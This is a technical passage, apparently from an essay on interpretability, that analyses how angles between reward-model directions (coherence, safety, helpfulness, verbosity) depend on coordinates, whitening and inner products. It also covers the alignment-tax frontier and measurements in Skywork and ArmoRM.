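Unless two weight vectors are parallel, a suitable A can give them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1, so even the cosine's sign depends on the coordinates. In both coordinate systems, the cosine still determines whether a step along one direction raises the other score, as shown earlier, but the steps are different. A step along w₂ in the new coordinates is (1, 0.1), which corresponds to (1, 0.01) in the old ones and barely changes the second coordinate.

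The final normalisation in Llama reward models multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned gain. Folding these gains into the head's weights would leave every score unchanged but change the angles between the head's rows. Nadaf's software doesn't fold the gains into the rows, and it computes mean differences from hidden states before the normalisation. A cosine between a row and a mean difference therefore compares a vector that applies after the normalisation with one taken before it.

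Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, trace much of the confusion to the way software stores vectors. A row of the head or a probe's weight vector is a readout, which turns a hidden state into a number. A mean difference is a displacement, a change from one hidden state to another. Software stores both as lists of 4,096 numbers, but under a change of coordinates A, a readout w becomes A⁻ᵀw and a displacement d becomes Ad. Their dot product w·d, which is the change in score that the displacement causes, stays the same, but the cosine between them can change.

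Yao and colleagues group common measures by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The table shows part of their list and adds w·d and score correlation, classified by the same reasoning.

| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix | w·d, score correlation, whether two subspaces intersect |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | Cosines, angles between subspaces |
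| Rotation only | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering step |

By this reasoning, researchers can compare the direction of a probe with that of a steering vector if they accept the model's own coordinates up to rotation and uniform scaling. Using the probe's weights as a steering vector requires more, because the vector's length then matters too. The whitened mean difference from the previous section, C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), transforms like a readout, so it is the same kind of object as a probe. In experiments by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the cosine between these two was 0.30, higher than the cosine of either with the plain mean difference.

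Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has particular coordinates, and that distances in them matter when someone adds a vector of fixed length. But they argue that an angle measured in these coordinates describes one set of parameters and the training run that produced it, so researchers should check that it is stable across runs before they generalise. The problem is worse inside attention, where the model compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot products. In standard attention, developers could apply an invertible matrix A to the queries and A⁻ᵀ to the keys without changing the model's output, so a cosine between two keys has no fixed meaning. The ordinary hidden states between layers do not have this freedom.

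### Whitening

One remedy is to whiten the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening replaces h with Σ^(−1/2)(h − h̄), which makes the covariance matrix the identity. A readout w then becomes Σ^(1/2)w. The cosine between two whitened readouts equals the score correlation above, so the angle between reward heads now depends on the data.

A displacement d, by contrast, becomes Σ^(−1/2)d, and the dot product of two displacements becomes d₁ᵀΣ⁻¹d₂. In the example with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9, the whitened cosine of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0.9 if the vectors are rows of a head and −0.9 if they are mean differences. The second value is negative because the two coordinates nearly always rise together, so a shift that raises only the first leaves the second lower than expected. A whitened cosine is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states which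 kind of vector it compares.

Whitening can also use the Fisher information matrix F instead of the covariance of the hidden states. F measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each change. RLHF usually includes a penalty that limits how far these probabilities can drift from those of the original model, and *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) approximates the penalty for a small displacement δ as ½δᵀFδ. Replacing δ with F^(1/2)δ gives coordinates in which displacements of equal length incur the same penalty in every direction. In these coordinates, the dot product of two readouts v and c becomes vᵀF⁻¹c. The resulting angle suits questions about what training can achieve for a given penalty, whereas an ordinary angle assumes that displacements of equal length in the original coordinates incur the same penalty.

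### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, of which the ordinary dot product is one example. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, look for one that reflects the meaning of concepts. They start from the last step of a language model, which computes the probability of the next token y after a text x as

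P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the final hidden state and γ(y) is the unembedding vector, which holds the output weights for token y. For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves every probability the same but can change the angles between vectors. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it does not determine the angles.

Park and colleagues add a principle to settle the matter. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. A causal inner product makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular. To estimate one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its language gives almost no information about its gender,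 and likewise for other separable concepts. This leads to

⟨γ₁, γ₂⟩ = γ₁ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ₂

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The result equals an ordinary dot product after whitening with Cov(γ)^(−1/2), which *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses to compare concepts across languages. The formula isn't unique. The principle leaves d numbers undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 for simplicity.

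The causal inner product was tested on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, each estimated from 4 to 63 word pairs. Most concepts were nearly perpendicular, while related ones, such as different verb forms, were not. Ordinary cosines gave similar results in this model, with exceptions such as word frequency, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but ordinary cosines did not. The causal inner product also turns a direction between words into a vector that can be added to a hidden state. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king", without shifting the model's preference between "king" and "King".

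Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, dispute what the near-perpendicular directions show. Using the code from a follow-up by Park's group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, they replaced its animal categories with groups of random words ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") and found the same geometry, as they did with random, untrained unembedding vectors. Words for joy were centred near zero on the sadness axis, rather than at the negative values one would expect for an opposite. They attribute these results to the near-perpendicularity expected by chance, combined with whitening, which pushes the vocabulary's vectors apart. If a model had as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented set of categories would pass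 the test.

A value near zero after whitening is weak evidence that two concepts are independent. Values far from zero are more informative, but the choice of word pairs can produce some of them. For example, if E, F and G are the vectors for an English word and its French and German translations, the directions F − E and G − F have a cosine of about −0.5 even when all three vectors are random.

An exact causal inner product can't show whether coherence and safety conflict. The two criteria count as causally separable, since a text can be clear and dangerous or muddled and harmless, and the inner product makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular by definition. The estimate from the vocabulary is also hard to apply. No pair of single words differs only in coherence, a limitation that Golechha and colleagues also raise for sycophancy and truthfulness. Reward models have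 no unembedding vectors, since a reward head has replaced them, and Park and colleagues leave the middle layers of language models to future work.

### Criteria that occupy several dimensions

A criterion may need more than one direction. Safety could have separate directions for privacy, violence and self-harm, and all the weighted sums of these directions form a subspace. Comparing directions one pair at a time can miss an overlap with this subspace. Suppose the coherence direction has a cosine of 0.2 with each of 25 mutually perpendicular safety directions. Each cosine is on the border of what Nadaf's software classifies as orthogonal, but the squared cosines add up to 25 × 0.2² = 1, so the coherence direction lies entirely inside the safety subspace.

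The sum of squared cosines is the squared length of a unit vector's projection onto the subspace. Young calls it τ and also gives a version for directions that aren't perpendicular to each other. If v is the unit vector and the columns of W are the directions, then

τ = (Wᵀv)ᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹(Wᵀv)

The middle factor prevents double counting where the directions overlap. For a random v and a subspace of k dimensions, τ averages k/d, so the chance level grows with k. With k = 100 and d = 4,096, it is 0.024, equivalent to a cosine of 0.16.

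When both criteria occupy subspaces, researchers compare them using principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to those already found in their own subspace, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. To compute them, researchers form matrices Q₁ and Q₂, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles.

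For example, let coherence occupy the first two axes of a four-dimensional space, and let (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) span the safety subspace. Then

Q₁ᵀQ₂ = [0.8 0; 0 0]

The singular values are 0.8 and 0, so the angles are 37 and 90 degrees. The criteria share most of one dimension and are otherwise perpendicular. Large subspaces also partly align by chance. For example, two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have a first principal angle of about 72 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.31.

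Principal angles never exceed 90 degrees, because a subspace that contains w also contains −w. They can show that two criteria use the same dimensions, but not whether the criteria reinforce each other or conflict there. Determining that requires comparing the signed directions.

### Removing one direction from another

Researchers sometimes want the part of the coherence direction that has nothing to do with safety. The Gram-Schmidt procedure subtracts the projection of one vector onto the other:

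w₁′ = w₁ − (w₁·w₂ / |w₂|²) w₂

The remainder w₁′, or residual, is perpendicular to w₂, so a step along it leaves the safety score unchanged. If w₁ has length 1, the residual has length √(1 − cos²θ). A step of length 1 along the residual raises coherence by this same amount, compared with 1 for a step along w₁. For a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5, the gain is 0.87, so keeping safety unchanged reduces the gain by only 13 per cent. The gain falls to 0.34 at a cosine of 0.94, the average that Mittal and colleagues found between value directions in Qwen2.5-7B with their all-values pairs.

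A short residual may consist largely of estimation error. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes a related problem in image models, where traits that often appear together in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones, have similar directions. It adds a penalty that pushes the directions toward right angles, but notes that too strong a penalty will probably produce random perpendicular directions that no longer represent their concepts. The order of subtraction also matters, because removing safety from coherence gives a different pair of vectors from removing coherence from safety.

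ArmoRM's verbosity correction is a Gram-Schmidt step with a different inner product. Wang and colleagues chose what multiple of the verbosity row to subtract from each other row using Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, on UltraFeedback. With ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the multiple would be w₁ᵀΣw₂ / w₂ᵀΣw₂, which is the Gram-Schmidt formula with the covariance matrix Σ inserted. If the coherence row is (1, 0), the verbosity row is (0, 1), the variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.9, the corrected coherence row is (1, −0.9). Its score no longer correlates with verbosity in the data. However, the correction widens the angle between the two rows from 90 to 132 degrees, so a step along the corrected row lowers the verbosity score.

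### Which measure to use

The measures differ in what they assume, and the choice depends on what one wants to know.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does a step along the coherence row raise the safety score? | Cosine of the two rows, in the model's own coordinates; the norms give the size |
| What does a particular displacement d do to the safety score? | The dot product w·d |
| Do the more coherent responses in a dataset also score higher on safety? | Score correlation, within prompts for Bradley-Terry models |
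| How do two criteria interact when training penalises changes in output? | Cosine after whitening with the Fisher information |
| Do two groups of directions share dimensions? | Principal angles, which have no sign |
| How much can coherence rise while the safety score stays fixed? | Length of the Gram-Schmidt residual |

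## What an angle implies for a trade-off

A cosine gives the side effect of a step straight along one of two directions. Developers can also choose steps that aim partly at each criterion, so they need to know which combinations of gains are possible. Young works this out for safety and capability, where capability means performance on general tasks such as mathematics or coding. Safety training often makes a model worse at such tasks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. The algebra is not specific to these two criteria, so coherence could replace capability.

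### The largest safety gain for a given capability change

Let v be the safety direction and c the capability direction, both of length 1, with an angle α between them. A small shift δ in the hidden state changes safety by ΔS = v·δ and capability by ΔC = c·δ. The shift has a maximum length B, a budget that stands in for the usual training penalty on changes in the model's output. (To match that penalty closely, one would measure α after whitening with the Fisher information matrix.) Young proves that

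ΔS ≤ ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The proof needs only two dimensions. Rotate the space so that c = (1, 0) and v = (cos α, sin α). Any part of δ outside the plane of v and c uses up budget without changing either score, so the best shifts have the form (x, y). Their effects are

ΔC = x and ΔS = x cos α + y sin α

Once ΔC fixes x, only y remains to choose. Since sin α is never negative for angles up to 180 degrees, y should be as large as possible. The largest value within the budget x² + y² ≤ B² is y = √(B² − x²), and substituting it gives the bound. The shift (x, √(B² − x²)) reaches this bound, so no tighter bound exists.

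As ΔC runs from −B to B, the bound traces half of an ellipse, but only part of that curve is a Pareto frontier. To see which part, take a shift of length B that points along c and turn it gradually toward v. If it has turned by an angle φ, then

ΔC = B cos φ and ΔS = B cos(α − φ)

Turning the shift from c toward v raises safety and lowers capability, so the two trade off. Turning it past v lowers both. The Pareto frontier therefore runs from ΔC = B cos α, where the shift points along v, to ΔC = B, where it points along c.

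With B = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Angle | Capability change after a full push for safety (ΔS = 1) | Largest safety gain with capability fixed | Largest equal gain on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The second column is cos α and the third is sin α. The last is cos(α/2), because the shift that benefits both criteria equally lies halfway between their directions.

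At 60 degrees, a developer who holds capability fixed gains 0.87 in safety. A shift straight along v would gain 1 in safety and 0.5 in capability, which is better on both, so the fixed-capability outcome lies on the bound but not on the frontier. At 120 degrees, holding capability fixed also gains 0.87 in safety, but that outcome is on the frontier because any further safety gain would reduce capability.

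When developers train on a weighted sum of two scores, the best shift points along the same weighted sum of v and c, and non-negative weights always lead to a point on the frontier. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and an angle of 120 degrees, the score with the smaller weight fell. At that angle, a score needs at least a third of the total weight to avoid falling.

### Competition without interference

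If the safety and capability directions are perpendicular, pushing for safety doesn't change capability. Both gains still come out of the same budget. With B = 1, a developer can gain 1 in safety, 1 in capability, or at most 0.71 in each if the gains are equal.

To gain 1 in both criteria, a shift must have a length of at least 1/cos(α/2), which is 1.15 at 60 degrees, 1.41 at 90 degrees and 2 at 120 degrees. The training penalty grows roughly with the square of the length, so the penalty for the joint gain is about 1.33, 2 and 4 times the penalty for gaining 1 in a single criterion. At a right angle, the joint penalty therefore equals the sum of the penalties for the two separate gains. It is lower than that sum at smaller angles and higher at larger ones.

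Competition during training is poor evidence that two directions conflict. Even at 60 degrees, where improving either criterion also improves the other, the frontier runs from a capability gain of 1 and a safety gain of 0.5 to a capability gain of 0.5 and a safety gain of 1. A developer who compares only the best models for a given training budget will see safety rise as capability falls, although both are higher than in the original model. Distinguishing conflict from competition requires comparing the trained models with the original.

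### The tax rate loses the sign

Young summarises the relation between safety and capability with a single number, the tax rate τ defined earlier. Here it is computed from the projection of v onto the subspace spanned by the capability directions. With one capability direction, τ = cos²α.

When training must leave every one of those capabilities unchanged, the tax rate τ determines the largest possible safety gain, which is B√(1 − τ). A rate of 0.75 therefore allows half the gain that a rate of zero would. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) pursues this kind of training by restricting safety updates to changes that barely affect how the model processes general tasks.

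Squaring the cosine removes its sign. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees both give a tax rate of 0.25, although a full push for safety raises capability by 0.5 in the first case and lowers it by 0.5 in the second. The sign doesn't affect the largest safety gain possible with capability held fixed, which is 0.87 in both cases, but it is needed to predict how ordinary safety training will change capability.

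The problem is worse with several capabilities. Suppose safety has a cosine of 0.5 with mathematics and −0.5 with persuasive writing, and the mathematics and persuasive writing directions are perpendicular. The tax rate τ is 0.5, which doesn't show that a full push for safety improves the model's mathematics and weakens its persuasive writing. The signed cosines do show this, so it is useful to report them alongside τ.

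The angle α in the frontier equation has the same problem. Young describes it as the principal angle between the safety and capability subspaces, but principal angles never exceed 90 degrees, so under that definition a full push for safety could never lower capability. The equation can describe a conflict only if α is the signed angle between the two directions.

Young's own interpretation goes wrong at the extreme. The paper calls the case where α is near 0 and τ is near 1 the "entangled regime", in which any safety gain costs nearly the same amount of capability. But at α = 0, cos α is 1 and sin α is 0, so the frontier equation reduces to

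ΔS = ΔC

Safety and capability change by equal amounts at both 0 and 180 degrees, in the same direction at 0 and in opposite directions at 180, where ΔS = −ΔC. In both cases, safety can't change while capability stays fixed. τ is 1 in both, so it can't distinguish the best possible relation from the worst.

Two remarks about entanglement in Young's paper require opposite angles. Young writes that if safety and a dangerous capability share a direction, removing the danger means removing the capability. This holds only if a step toward safety lowers the capability, which puts the two directions at 180 degrees. Young also suggests that capable models may be harder to misuse, because the representations behind a capability also activate the model's safety features. That would require an angle near 0 degrees.

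The mistake is in the paper's interpretation of the frontier equation and does not affect the equation itself. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026), a March revision under a new title, again presents the frontier and the scaling law.

### Holding a third direction fixed

Two criteria can also interact through a third. Coherence and safety may both overlap with response length, for instance, and a developer may want to improve them without making responses longer or shorter. Let v₁ be the coherence direction, v₂ the safety direction and c the length direction, all with norm 1, and write

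ρ = v₁·v₂, a = v₁·c, b = v₂·c

If length has to stay fixed, the shift must be perpendicular to c. Only the parts of v₁ and v₂ that are perpendicular to c then matter, namely v₁ − ac and v₂ − bc. Their norms are √(1 − a²) and √(1 − b²), and their dot product is ρ − ab. The cosine between them is therefore

(ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

This expression is called the partial correlation in statistics. Young shows that when a capability is held fixed, the trade-off between two safety objectives follows the earlier frontier equation, with the partial correlation in place of cos α.

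| ρ | a | b | Cosine with the third direction fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.33 |
| −0.36 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.70 |

In the first row, coherence and safety are perpendicular, but both increase with length. A push for coherence would make responses longer, so keeping length fixed requires part of the shift to run against c. That part also lowers safety, so holding length fixed creates a conflict. In the second row, safety decreases with length, so the part of the shift that runs against c raises safety. The third row is the earlier example in which an apparent conflict between coherence and safety came entirely from length.

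Young concludes from the second row that if two objectives overlap with a capability in opposite directions, preserving that capability should make them easier to reconcile. In the paper's example, harmlessness and helpfulness conflict partly because changes in reasoning help one and hurt the other, so holding the reasoning direction fixed removes that source of conflict.

The improvement is only in normalised gains, where each gain is divided by the largest gain the constraint still allows. A constraint can't improve outcomes in ordinary units, because every shift that satisfies it was already available. For the second row with B = 1, the largest equal gain is 0.71 with or without the constraint, while the normalised gain is 0.82. For the first row, the constraint lowers the largest equal gain from 0.71 to 0.50.

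The constraint can still be useful when training pushes for only one criterion. In the second row, a full push for coherence with length fixed raises coherence by 0.87 and safety by 0.29. Without the constraint, the same push would raise coherence by 1 and leave safety unchanged.

Second, opposite signs guarantee a higher cosine only if ρ is zero or positive. The last row of the table is a counterexample for negative ρ. Most of the coherence direction there lies along c, so removing c leaves a short remainder. The inner product with safety goes from −0.5 to −0.42, but the remainder is so short that the cosine falls to −0.70. Before constraining a capability, a developer should compute the whole expression rather than only check the signs of a and b.

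### Whether larger models have a smaller tax

Young divides the tax rate into two parts:

τ = τ₀ + R(d)

Here d is the model's width, the number of entries in its hidden states. The first part, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves and does not shrink as models grow. Young suggests that persuasion and manipulation use the same skills, such as modelling a reader's beliefs and anticipating objections, so making a model larger would not separate them. Similarly, much of what a chemist knows is relevant to making dangerous compounds.

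The second part, R(d), comes from crowding. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for unrelated features can't all be perpendicular. If the model spreads them out well, they overlap about as much as random directions do. Accidental overlaps between safety and m′ capability directions then add a term on the order of m′/d to the tax rate, as in Young's scaling law. For example, if τ₀ is 0.2, m′ is 100 and the constant in front of m′/d is 1, doubling the width d from 4,096 to 8,192 lowers the tax rate from 0.224 to 0.212, and no width brings it below 0.2.

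As width grows, side effects shrink more slowly than the tax rate because they depend on the cosine, not its square. Halving the accidental part of a side effect requires quadrupling the width. Accidental overlaps are equally likely to be positive or negative, so crowding should raise some capabilities during safety training and lower others.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) provides some support for the crowding assumption. In four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the average squared cosine between a model's unembedding vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/d. Geometry prevents the overlaps from being much smaller. By a bound the paper cites, 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions must include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.015.

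These vectors represent tokens, but directions for safety or capability may behave differently. In a small artificial model that Liu and colleagues trained, frequent features had small overlaps that shrank with width, while rare features overlapped more. If safety depends on features that are rare in the training data, R(d) could fall more slowly than m′/d. Liu and colleagues also observe that growth from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seems to come mainly from extra layers, which don't change d. Even if Young's law is correct, the largest models may therefore gain little from it.

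### Testable predictions

Researchers could test the theory in two ways. Before any safety training, they could estimate v and a direction for each capability, then use the signed cosines to forecast which benchmark scores will rise or fall. They could also measure each capability's tax rate across models of different widths. As width increases, the rate should approach zero if the capability's overlap with safety is accidental, and level off above zero if the overlap comes from the task.

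For small shifts within the same budget, no training method should exceed the frontier, and methods that don't choose the best shift should fall below it. Young expects this of uniform model averaging, which mixes the parameters of different models in the same proportion throughout.

Young leaves these tests to future work and instead argues that the theory explains five earlier empirical findings. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, since the findings were known before the theory. The tax rate also makes known results easier to fit, because a rate of 0.25 is compatible with both a rise and a fall in capability. Forecasts from signed cosines could be refuted more clearly.

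### Linearity, a single layer and small shifts

The frontier equation assumes that safety and capability both change linearly with the hidden state. Young defines c as a gradient, so the linear approximation for capability should hold for small enough shifts even if the full relation is curved. The equation also assumes that v represents safety. If v captures only a tendency to refuse requests, the frontier describes the trade-off between capability and refusals, whether or not more refusals make the model safer.

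Young also represents all the effects of training by one shift δ, averaged over inputs, which can hide large effects. If training raises capability by 0.5 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half, ΔC is zero. An attacker can look for the prompts where safety falls, so Young restricts the theory to average performance and expects the tax for safety under attack to be higher.

A shift at one layer also doesn't describe what happens in the rest of the network. Directions that are perpendicular at one layer may still affect each other in later layers, and experiments in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) indicate that perpendicularity alone doesn't guarantee independence throughout a model. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) challenges the more basic premise that safety has its own subspace.

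The restriction to small shifts matters most for perpendicular directions. According to the frontier equation, a step of any length along v does not reduce capability when the angle is 90 degrees. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, reach a different result for steering. They assume that a steering vector acts as random noise on questions unrelated to its purpose, raising the scores of some answers and lowering others. The model exponentiates these scores to get probabilities, so raising a wrong answer's score adds more weight than lowering it by the same amount removes. The total weight of the wrong answers therefore tends to grow with the square of the vector's length.

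If P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering and r is the steering strength, a simplified form of their bound is

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 + k²r²/2))

where k measures how much noise the vector introduces. In their experiments, fitted values of k ranged from 0.33 to 0.66. With P₀ = 0.8 and k = 0.5, the bound is 0.78 at strength 1, 0.73 at strength 2 and 0.57 at strength 4. The improvement in the targeted behaviour is at first roughly proportional to r, so small steering vectors buy a lot of it for little loss.

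Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 13B with vectors for harmful and racist behaviour. They scored behaviour from −1 to 1 and measured helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to multiple-choice questions in subjects such as international law and medical genetics. Both followed the predicted curves. A strength of 2.5 was enough to move the behaviour score from negative to positive, with only a moderate loss of helpfulness.

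A shift at a right angle therefore leaves capability unchanged only to a first approximation, and the loss grows faster than the gain as the shift gets longer. Fine-tuning may avoid some of this loss. Wolf and colleagues point out that it takes many small steps and can account for several behaviours at once, so its effect on unrelated questions need not be random.

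## Angles and shared neurons measured inside reward models

Young's frontier equation takes an angle as its input. Nadaf measured such angles in two working reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. In both, the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity all form acute angles (positive cosines) with one another. Taken at face value, these measurements imply that a step toward any one criterion also raises the other three.

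### Four criteria in Skywork and ArmoRM

The pairs come from RewardBench, with 200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. Skywork's head has only one row, so its four directions must be mean differences over these pairs, taken at the final layer. ArmoRM's directions could be mean differences or rows of the head, because the software accepts both and Nadaf doesn't specify which. Mean differences seem more likely, since the four criteria match the four sets of pairs.

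| Model | Lowest cosine | Highest cosine | Range of angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.534 | 0.917 | 24° to 58° |
| ArmoRM | 0.341 | 0.954 | 17° to 70° |

The four criteria form six pairs, and Nadaf reports only the lowest and highest cosines, without error bars. The cosine between safety and helpfulness could therefore be anywhere in these ranges. All the values are far above the 0.016 typical of random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. But if the hidden states vary mainly along about twenty axes, a cosine of 0.34 is only 1.5 standard deviations from zero.

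Each model also uses mostly the same parts to score the four criteria. For each criterion, Nadaf identified the ten of each model's 64 attention and feed-forward parts that contributed most to the score. Any two criteria shared nine or ten of these in Skywork and six to eight in ArmoRM, whereas two random sets of ten would typically share one or two. The last feed-forward part was nearly always among them. The same late layers therefore score every kind of pair, but this is compatible with any angle between the criteria.

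### What the pairs have in common

The better response in a RewardBench pair is often better in several ways. According to Tanwar and Atanasova, one subset pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and another pairs Llama 2 Chat 70B with Guanaco 13B. The second subset has "length" in its name and contains 95 pairs, so it is probably Nadaf's verbosity set. A mean difference over such pairs includes everything that separates a strong model's writing from a weak model's.

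Mittal and colleagues found a similar problem when their pairs all contrasted compliance with violation. The formula from that case, a²/(a² + 1), where a is the length of the shared part divided by the length of the specific part, would reproduce Skywork's whole range with values of a between 1.1 and 3.3.

Most of what the four RewardBench directions share would have to come from something other than Skywork's reward direction. Nadaf also estimated directions for six concepts from separate pairs, and their cosines with Skywork's head weights were between 0.25 and 0.34. If the RewardBench directions have similar cosines with the head weights, the reward direction would contribute only about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the cosine between any two of them. The other 0.44 or more would come from differences that don't change the score at the head, such as differences in style.

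Two of the six concepts, confidence and hedging, have nearly the same cosine with the head in Skywork (0.26 and 0.25), although they are close to opposites and would be expected to have cosines of opposite sign. Presumably the positive examples for both concepts share some feature that Skywork rewards, and this feature outweighs the contrast that the pairs were meant to isolate.

The verbosity concept raises a similar doubt. Its cosine with Skywork's head is 0.32, which suggests that Skywork rewards length. But Skywork tended to score the longer versions lower when Nadaf gave it three pairs with the same content at different lengths. Three pairs are very few, but both results can be true. Ignoring the final normalisation, a positive cosine only means that the verbose examples scored higher on average in the pairs used to estimate the direction.

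The positive cosines may still reflect a real tendency for safer responses to be more helpful. RewardBench can't show whether this tendency exists, because its pairs don't isolate one criterion at a time.

### Nearly perpendicular rows with correlated scores

An informal audit of ArmoRM, posted online without peer review, got different results for the nineteen rows in the model's head. The auditor compared the rows with one another and used them to score 1,600 responses from HH-RLHF, a 2022 Anthropic dataset with separate parts on helpfulness and harmlessness. The rows were nearly perpendicular, but their scores had an average absolute correlation of 0.45. The audit gives a correlation of 0.86 between safety and honesty and 0.71 between safety and helpfulness.

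The audit's figures for named criteria are unreliable. Its labels include engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, but ArmoRM has no criteria with these names. Some labels must therefore be on the wrong rows, and "safety" may be one of them. Mislabeled rows don't affect an average over all the rows.

The audit reports an "orthogonality gap" of 0.038, where 0 means the rows are exactly perpendicular. If the gap is the average absolute cosine, it is about three times the 0.012 expected of random vectors but still very small. If it is the average squared cosine, a typical cosine is about 0.19, and some rows could overlap substantially.

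The auditor also fitted a line that predicts the correlation between two scores from the cosine of their rows. Over the 171 pairs of rows, the cosines accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in the correlations. This figure describes how the correlations differ between pairs, not how much of the correlation is caused by overlap between rows. If every correlation were exactly 0.4 plus half the cosine, the cosines would account for all the variation between pairs, yet the scores of perpendicular rows would still have a correlation of 0.4.

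Rows can be nearly perpendicular even when their scores are strongly correlated and the mean differences are nearly parallel. Suppose a hidden state has three uncorrelated coordinates. The first represents general quality and has a variance of 50. The second is specific to helpfulness and the third to safety, each with a variance of 1. The rows are (0.3, 0.95, 0) for helpfulness and (0.3, 0, 0.95) for safety. On average, more helpful responses differ from less helpful ones by (5, 1, 0), and safer responses differ from less safe ones by (5, 0, 1).

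| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Cosine of the two rows | 0.09 |
| Correlation of the two scores | 0.83 |
| Cosine of the two mean differences | 0.96 |

A step of length 1 along the helpfulness row raises the safety score by only 0.09. But replacing a less helpful response with a more helpful one raises the safety score by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, because real responses differ mostly in general quality.

This kind of geometry is plausible because of how Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM. Its frozen layers had already learned to separate preferred from rejected responses with a single score, so the hidden states probably vary a lot along an axis of general quality. All nineteen rows take these same hidden states as input.

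Linear regression then gives that axis a small weight. When coordinates are uncorrelated, the weight on each is its covariance with the rating divided by its variance. In the example, general quality has a covariance of 15 and gets a weight of 15/50 = 0.3, while the specific coordinate has a covariance of only 0.95 and gets a weight of 0.95/1 = 0.95. Rows fitted this way can look almost unrelated even when their ratings have a lot in common.

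The auditor pooled responses to different prompts, which could also raise the correlations. If dangerous prompts tend to produce responses that score low on several criteria, the pooled scores will be correlated even if the scores for responses to the same prompt are not.

How the two scores change during training depends on which responses the language model can produce. While it replaces poor responses with generally better ones, both scores should rise. When those easy improvements run out, it may find responses that raise one score and leave the other unchanged, which nearly perpendicular rows allow.

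### Coherence and safety in ArmoRM

Nadaf's four criteria don't include coherence, and a published cosine between ArmoRM's coherence and safety rows is hard to find. It would be easy to compute from the public weights but harder to interpret, partly because of the verbosity correction.

Suppose the coherence, safety and verbosity rows are perpendicular and have length 1, and the correction subtracts λ₁ times the verbosity row from the coherence row and λ₂ times from the safety row. The cosine between the corrected rows is

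λ₁λ₂ / √((1 + λ₁²)(1 + λ₂²))

If both multiples are 0.5, the cosine is 0.2. λ₂ is negative if safety scores fall with verbosity in the reference data, perhaps because safe responses are often short refusals. With λ₂ = −0.5, the cosine becomes −0.2. The correction alone can make coherence and safety appear to reinforce each other or conflict.

The coherence row may also be a weak measure of coherence. In the informal audit, it picked the more coherent response in 67 per cent of 82 HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in coherence, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

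Reward models trained on HelpSteer2 provide indirect evidence, because the dataset has no safety ratings. Wang and colleagues list two such models, with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, and both chose the safer response in over 90 per cent of RewardBench's safety pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained smaller models on the same ratings, and these scored barely better than guessing, with 57.4 per cent for Gemma 2B and 54.3 per cent for Mistral 7B.

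The association between well-rated and safe responses therefore depends on more than the ratings. Larger models may have learned more about what is safe in their original training. How the ratings are combined could also matter, since the larger models use weights tuned to RewardBench, while Zhang and colleagues average all the attributes in their own method. If they did the same for this baseline, verbosity and complexity counted as much as coherence, which would put short refusals at a disadvantage.

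### What a language model learns from one reward

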